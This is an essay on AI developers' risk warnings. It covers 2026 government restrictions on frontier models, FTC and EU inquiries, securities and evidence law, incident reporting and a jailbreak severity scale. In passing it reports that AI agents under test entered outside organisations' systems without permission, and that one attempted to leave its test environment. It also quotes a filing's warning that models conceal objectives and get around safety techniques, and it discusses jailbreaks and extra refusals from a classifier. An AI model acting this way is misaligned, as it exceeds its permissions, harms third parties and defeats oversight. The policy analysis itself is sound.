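The similar treatment of OpenAI's Sol is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic's trouble came only from its own warnings. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so officials who used Mythos as their standard had reason to examine Sol whatever OpenAI said about it. The case isn't a clean test, since the Mythos warning had already changed how Washington thought about all such models. Officials had also faced two weeks of complaints that they were singling out Anthropic, which gave them another reason to treat its main rival similarly.

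OpenAI still got better terms. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the shutdown of Fable 5. Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before the limited launch. But Anthropic had also briefed officials before its own launch, so early contact can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI's better political relations, its milder claims and the fact that nobody had reported a jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary may all have helped. With only two cases, outsiders can't separate the effects of these factors.

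People disagree even about whether OpenAI had a choice. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its limits as voluntary, but Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected anything so severe. The company said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said at the time of the wider release that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be true in law, but a company that had just watched the government take a rival's best product off the market would think hard before refusing a request.

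A model as strong as Mythos would probably have faced some government restriction in the summer of 2026 even without a dramatic warning. The dispute over foreign users and the hostility between the two sides help explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request. The warning made the order easy to defend in public. A lab that decides never to warn because of this would be overlooking what happened to GPT-5.6. Staying quiet protects a lab less than it hopes if officials restrict strong models anyway.

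### Allies and critics

The order treated America's allies the same as its adversaries. Britain's AISI had spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards, but everyone in Britain lost access to the model. The Spectator Australia quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying the country had been cut off "by a decision taken in another country". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules.

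Many American critics thought the order had made the country less safe. The open letter's signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said criminals don't care about export restrictions, and described getting a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. The Spectator Australia's writer, a self-described China hawk, took the hacking risk seriously but thought a government with a real suspicion about one foreign group should have gone after that group.

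Others were more worried about the precedent. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the order to the food regulator telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. They disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation, but they want Congress to pass a law with clear standards, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for. Dean Ball, another policy writer, argued that the United States now had a licensing system with rules that nobody, not even the officials running it, could know in advance.

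Mowshowitz harshly criticizes the government but also faults Anthropic. He thinks the company should have taken Fable down when officials asked and argued its case while the model was offline, even though he considered the request unjustified. This seems right, and not only in hindsight. Anthropic would have lost some sales and suffered some embarrassment from a weekend's pause, but it would have acted with the caution it urges on others and tested the officials' claim that they only wanted cooperation. They might still have imposed the order, but with a much weaker excuse.

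### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to some press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard many security experts think is impossible to meet. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government was evidently willing to rely on knowing who the users were, much as Anthropic had done in April. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer.

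Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had made the specific repair Sacks asked for by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the model would resist other techniques, and officials got no guarantee against future jailbreaks.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that Fable had become more restricted in coding and refused basic questions about biology. By Anthropic's own account, the technique gave access only to work that weaker models already do, so users were putting up with extra refusals for very little extra safety.

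Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its staff available during testing. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for joint research. The company is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

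The government gave up less. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (quoted in a Reuters report, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, techpartner.news). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, takes its title from this arrangement. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered more bluntly that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

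## How investigators, courts and investors use a developer's own statements

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market without having to prove anything in court. Most others who want to use a developer's statements against it have more to prove. A consumer regulator has to show that the developer misled people, and the victim of a cyberattack has to show that the developer was careless. The developer's own statements are often the easiest evidence to find and the hardest for the developer to dispute.

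US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. But the rules exempt statements by the opposing party, so a plaintiff suing an AI lab can show the jury the lab's blog posts and system cards. The exemption also covers what employees say about their own work while employed there. For example, Anthropic's head of alignment science has publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%, and a plaintiff could try to use that statement. However, a judge can exclude evidence that would prejudice a jury more than inform it.

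The lab can't use this exemption to introduce its own reassuring statements. If the other side quotes a passage misleadingly, the lab can insist that the jury hear the rest of it. A caveat in the same document as the warning is therefore more useful to the lab in court than one in a later interview.

### Four ways a statement comes back

People can cite a developer's warning as an admission that its product is dangerous, as David Sacks did with Anthropic's words when he defended the June order. In a lawsuit, such an admission would prove less than it seems to. For example, Anthropic has said that Mythos can write working exploits, but this doesn't show that Mythos wrote the one used in a particular break-in.

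A statement can also prove that the company knew about a danger before anyone was hurt. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before the company sold the car.

Suppose criminals used a jailbroken Fable 5 to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued Anthropic. The hospital would have to show that Anthropic could have foreseen such misuse, and it could cite Anthropic's statement at the launch that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks. The hospital would still need to prove that the safeguards were unreasonably weak and that Fable 5 made a difference, which would be hard if a weaker model could have done the same work. Anthropic's warning would give it little protection against the hospital's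 claim. Warnings often help manufacturers in court because a customer who ignored one shares the blame, but the hospital never used the product.

Regulators and state attorneys general can use a company's safety promises against it. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the video company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and Zoom settled. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general made a similar claim against OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

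Finally, an opponent can set one statement beside another that contradicts it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried this against SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. SolarWinds described strong password and access controls on its website, but in internal messages its staff described serious weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge let the fraud claim about the website go ahead but dismissed the claims about the risk warnings in the company's financial filings, because he considered those warnings adequate. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

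SolarWinds got into more trouble for its reassurances than for its warnings, and the same may happen to AI labs. Opponents can use a lab's warning about a model as an admission. If the lab also called the model safe, they can point to a possible contradiction, but they still have to show which statement was false, and both can be true if the safeguards work.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

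During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The FTC began investigating AI companies that summer, and on 14 October it sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before deciding whether to sue. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

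A demand like this isn't an accusation, and the FTC has not publicly alleged that either company broke the law. The FTC is using its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its long-standing tests, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

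Candid warnings should help a company against a charge of deception, because customers can hardly claim that it hid a danger it had announced. They help much less against a charge of unfairness. If an AI agent breaks into a server, the people whose data is stored there may never have heard of the company, and they couldn't have avoided the harm by reading its system card.

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials, according to Curi's source. That last request suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records. Such demands are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether these quote a particular warning or incident report. But the inquiry concerns incidents that the companies had themselves made public, so their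 disclosures matter to it.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. The agency told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but it named only Anthropic. Curi says this appears to confirm a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. That is possible, but the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and planned to send demands to more organisations, so its naming only Anthropic is weak evidence that it was singling the company out.

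Politics may still affect the case. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which had announced a week earlier that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. The FTC's usual remedy for a first violation is an order governing the company's future conduct, and in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover money. But a company that breaks such an order can face heavy fines, so a settlement could make voluntary safety promises binding.

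### The European inquiry

The European Commission is further from formal proceedings but has a more specific law, the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the act since August 2026. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

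*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Neither the Commission nor the FTC had yet formally accused either company of breaking the law.

The Act mainly requires makers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether these duties cover the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

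The companies can argue that they meant their tests to stay in the laboratory, so an accident didn't turn them into real-world tests. The Commission can answer that the agents entered the systems of real organisations. The companies' argument would be weaker for any model that customers could already use. If the exemption applies, a lab could have fewer duties while testing an unreleased model than after fixing it and putting it on sale, which would be an odd result for a safety law.

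Disclosing the incidents brought the companies trouble, but keeping quiet could have done so too. The organisations their agents had entered could have discovered the break-ins and gone public, and a regulator who first heard about them from a victim would probably have been less patient. The replies to the AI Office also carry a risk, because the Act allows a fine for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

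### What investors can complain about

US securities law mostly punishes companies for making a risk look smaller than it is. Investors who buy shares in an initial public offering (IPO) can sue if the company's registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one they needed. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. In 1995, Congress shielded many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an IPO.

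A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in 2018 that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a lab whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems risks misleading investors if it tells them only that such break-ins could happen.

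Overstating a danger is less likely to lead to a successful lawsuit. An exaggerated warning usually lowers the share price, so buyers have little to complain about, though sellers may have a case. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a suit by shareholders who had sold while the company falsely denied being in merger talks. Shareholders who sold in a panic over a danger that a lab knew was invented could make a similar argument.

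The law treats an AI capability warning differently if investors hear it as good news. A claim that a model outperforms nearly every human hacker may worry hospitals but please shareholders. If the claim were false, investors would have paid too much for their shares. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating how they used AI.

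### The dangers in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its Form S-1, which companies file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks. Mills (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section contains about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

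Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. The filing also contains more specific warnings about the models:

- They write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models.
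- They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- A catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

These warnings are weaker evidence of sincere concern than they would be in a speech. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because companies get sued for omitting risks and rarely for overstating them. The warning about human extinction is especially weak evidence, because no shareholder could collect damages for its omission if it came true. The admission that Anthropic may lose the ability to check its own models is more informative to investors, because it concerns a problem they might live to see and undercuts the company's claim to be good at safety.

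Nolan considers Anthropic's S-1 filing perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds it far too mild because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions are fair, since the filing is extreme for a prospectus but restrained for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor can find Anthropic's language inconsistent with its sales pitch, and a safety campaigner can find it inconsistent with Amodei's interviews.

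Shareholders can also invoke one of the safety commitments in the filing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law allows shareholders in a listed company of this kind to sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of it or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Many funds could meet the $2 million threshold. A suit would probably fail because the law gives directors wide discretion, but it could force Anthropic to make internal safety documents public.

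Anthropic told investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. It also warned of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the US Department of War, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

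That dispute began over limits on use, not a capability warning, but it raised the question of how far officials may punish a company for what it says. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. If the district court's reasoning survives, a developer will have some protection when officials punish it for speaking out, but officials could still use the developer's warnings as evidence that a model is dangerous.

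### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most detailed outside check of one of Anthropic's risk reports found an understatement, although critics usually accuse the company of exaggerating. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, compared this statement with a private version of the report and other internal data.

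The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), compares the two versions. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

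The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the company meets this threshold if it either observes such progress or *expects* it, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The answer "not yet" therefore covers only what Anthropic had observed.

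The company's position changed quickly over the next three months:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August, public report | Anthropic | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private report | Anthropic | Probably just below 2; more than 2 is plausible |
| Early November, amended S-1 | Anthropic | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by the time of its July models |
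| 10 November, amended S-1 | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, based on expected progress and not on what it has observed from current models |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those July models was low, but disputes how it had described a warning sign. The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate but left out an uncertainty that Anthropic had put in writing for METR. US courts have found statements of opinion misleading when a company similarly left out facts about the basis for its opinion that a reasonable investor would want to know. A plaintiff would still have to show that the omission mattered to investors, and Anthropic corrected its position in the S-1 before it sold any shares in the IPO.

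Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since methods for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals and, by Anthropic's own account, dangerous. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is much better than self-assessment, because someone outside the company saw the difference between the redacted and unredacted versions and could tell the public about it.

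### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's IPO, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that used the company's warnings to attack its reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* contrasts Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could escape human control with its decision to race "to build it first". It accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

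The signatories disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whose "effective accelerationism" movement wants AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also highlights Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. People can accuse a company of contradicting itself without agreeing on which of its positions is wrong, so it is easy to build a coalition around the charge. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's warnings are accurate.

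Parts of the charge are well supported. The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, though so had its main rivals. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. The claim that Anthropic acted "quietly" is weaker, because the company publishes each version of its safety policy. The charge of self-serving lobbying is hard to settle, because the rules Amodei proposes would also bind Anthropic.

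Amodei argued in September that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments. That is a reply to the charge that Anthropic contradicts itself by developing what it warns about, but not to the complaint about weakened pledges, because a company that thinks it must take part in a dangerous race has more reason to keep the limits it set for itself.

*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) openly ties the campaign to the coming IPO, so the critics also timed their warning for maximum attention. The campaign apparently did not deter investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center's own newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest IPO ever. Damage to a company's standing with researchers and recruits would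 take longer to appear.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The law now requires some safety statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act is similar but relies more on confidential reporting to officials.

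| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk | A summary of the training data |
| What officials get | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Technical documents on request; serious incidents "without undue delay" |
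| What the developer must not misstate | Catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, and whether it follows its own framework | Information it gives the Commission in reply to a request |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

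SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. California's attorney general could in principle sue a lab that invented a catastrophic danger to attract customers. Such a case would be difficult because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos was mostly about lesser harms than these.

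The ban could also apply to statements that understate risk. The good-faith exception would probably protect Anthropic against a claim that "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August report misled readers about whether the company had reached a threshold in its own framework. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

The incident rules also have gaps. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that partly fills this gap. It asks for a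 first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Developers can still largely decide whether the public hears about incidents like those of the summer.

### When a later fix becomes evidence

Companies might hesitate to repair a product after an accident if the repair could be taken as an admission that the product was unsafe. To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got past the old one. If someone had been harmed through that bypass before the repair, they could not have used the new classifier in federal court to prove that the old safeguards were defective.

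The rule covers only measures taken after the harm, so a safeguard that a lab added last month gets no protection in a lawsuit over an attack this month. A plaintiff can also use a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a better safeguard was feasible if the company denies it. State rules vary. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, in which the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. These rules govern evidence at trial, so they don't stop the FTC or the Commerce Department from asking about a repair during an investigation.

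Many courts admit a company's report on what went wrong even when they exclude evidence of the changes it made afterward. A lab that quietly updates a filter is therefore safer in court than one that also publishes a frank account of why the old filter failed, although other developers would learn more from the account.

### What aviation does, and whether AI has anything like it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US government then set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports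 for the FAA.

NASA removes identifying details from the safety reports it receives, then publishes lessons that other crews can use. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. A separate FAA programme spares airlines from fines if they report their own violations before the agency discovers them and then fix the cause. Federal law keeps official accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages.

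Parts of such a system exist for AI. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The European Commission must respect business secrets, and it takes commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets fines. Leading labs share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but as a private industry group it can't promise leniency from regulators. The White House's October mandate requires companies to report incidents immediately, but that requirement doesn't itself protect them.

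A system like aviation's would not have protected OpenAI or Anthropic from this autumn's inquiries. Breaking into another organisation's computers looks much more like an accident or a crime than a near miss, and aviation's promise of immunity covers neither. Such a system could help with the cases that come before such accidents, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. Labs now have little reason to publish these cases, because each one could later be used to prove that they knew of the danger.

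Anonymity would be harder in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual failure could easily identify the model and its maker. A confidential reporting system for AI would probably have to delay its reports or combine several cases into one, so other labs would learn about failures later and in less detail.

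## Writing a warning that holds up when it is quoted back

A lab that can't report a danger anonymously can still word its warning carefully. The riskiest wording describes a model as dangerous in all circumstances, because the lab will usually want to sell some version of it within months. Careful wording can make the warning consistent with the later release and help people who read both see why, though it can't stop an official from acting on the warning or quoting half a sentence of it.

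### An announcement that goes wrong

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, finishes a model called Heron and publishes this in March:

> Heron can break into almost any computer. It is too dangerous to release, so only trusted partners will have access.

In May, Larkfield adds filters and sells the filtered model to the public as Heron Safe. A week later, a researcher bypasses a filter and gets a description of a minor software flaw.

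An official now argues that Larkfield is selling a weapon it had called too dangerous to release, with safeguards that don't work. A sceptic says the company exaggerated in March to attract customers. A regulator asks which of the two statements was false. Larkfield replies that its warning was about Heron without filters, but the announcement didn't mention filters, so the reply sounds like an excuse. Larkfield also can't defend the phrase "almost any computer", because it had tested Heron on only one browser.

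The official assumes that the bypass reached the dangerous abilities, but it may not have. Nothing in the March announcement would help a reader notice that assumption.

### Six steps

Larkfield could have avoided most of this by drafting the warning in this order:

1. Name the exact model and say whether its safeguards were on.
2. Give the comparison and the budget.
3. Separate what the tests measured from what the company fears.
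4. Say what would justify a later release.
5. Have an outside tester publish at the same time.
6. Agree with officials what happens if a safeguard fails.

The state of the safeguards comes first because everything else in the warning depends on it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a sketch of how a developer might argue that a model adds little cyber risk, distinguishes two claims that Larkfield blurred. An inability claim is that a system can't do something even without safeguards, while a control claim is that it can't do it with the existing safeguards in place. Larkfield learned in March that it could not make an inability claim about Heron, and in May it made a control claim about Heron Safe. Readers can tell that these are compatible only if they know that the safeguards were off in the March tests.

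The budget matters for claims about safeguards as well as claims about danger. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 50 tries on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies ban accounts. Still, quoting only the 1.4% makes Astra sound much safer than saying an attacker has even odds after 50 tries.

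A warning should also include the developer's fears, because tests always lag behind what people will try. Larkfield might reasonably have inferred from its browser results that Heron threatened other software, but it should have labelled this as an inference.

A company must be able to meet its condition for release. If the condition were that nobody can get past the safeguards, Heron would never reach the market. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Skilled testers can also find bypasses quickly. Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A sensible condition therefore specifies how much effort the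 safeguards must withstand and which abilities must stay out of reach even if someone bypasses them.

An outside tester is useful only if it can disagree with the company in public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the reward programmes OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological and chemical jailbreaks bind researchers to secrecy. Under Anthropic's programme, researchers need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Under its newer programme for hacking jailbreaks, by contrast, anyone can submit a finding without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. The restrictions Gleave describes are real, though he may gain from wider outside testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

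The agreement with officials should settle who checks a reported jailbreak, how long they have, and which findings lead to which response. CNAS wants the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before officials choose a response. The mildest response would be a patch, and stronger ones include broader safeguard repairs, identity checks for users, and cutting off public access. Officials could ignore such a plan in an emergency, but if it were public they would have to explain why.

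### The announcement rewritten

Following the six steps, Larkfield might have published this instead:

> We tested Heron 1.0 with its safeguards switched off. It turned 31 of 50 known browser flaws into working attacks. Our previous model managed 4, with the same software and the same limit of $200 per flaw. The browser's sandbox was off, and we have not tested Heron on a defended network. We fear that criminals could use Heron against organisations that are slow to install patches, but we have not measured this. We will not offer Heron to the public without safeguards. We plan to sell a version with safeguards once outside testers have attacked them for 500 hours without getting Heron to write any attack that our previous model can't. We expect people to find smaller bypasses after that. If a bypass gets Heron to write such an attack, we will suspend the public version within a day of confirming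 it. Our testers are publishing their own report today, and we are also publishing the response plan we agreed with the government.

When Larkfield puts Heron Safe on sale in May, it is doing what it said it would do. When the researcher obtains the minor flaw, Larkfield can point to its March statement that it expected smaller bypasses. But if the researcher had obtained a working attack of the kind the March announcement describes, an official could quote that announcement and demand that Larkfield suspend the model. The rewritten announcement therefore protects Larkfield only while its safeguards prevent such attacks.

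A warning this precise has drawbacks. Fewer journalists would report it, so fewer hospitals might hear about the danger. A plaintiff would also find "31 of 50" a more useful admission than a vague boast. The figure of 500 hours is a judgment, and Larkfield could quietly drop its promise if a rival released a similar model. Good drafting might not have protected Anthropic in June either. In April it had named a rough condition for selling models of this class, and David Sacks still used its warnings against it.

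### Grading a jailbreak

The hardest part of Larkfield's response plan is deciding how serious a bypass is. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. In early July it published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a common scale it was preparing with its partners that uses four criteria. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

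| Criterion | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Greatly speeds up even experts | Weaker models or public tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
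| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or just as easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

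The capability gain from finding the same flaw depends on the date, because other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a logging software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would score highly, but one that finds it today gives an attacker no added capability because every scanner detects it.

### Two cases scored

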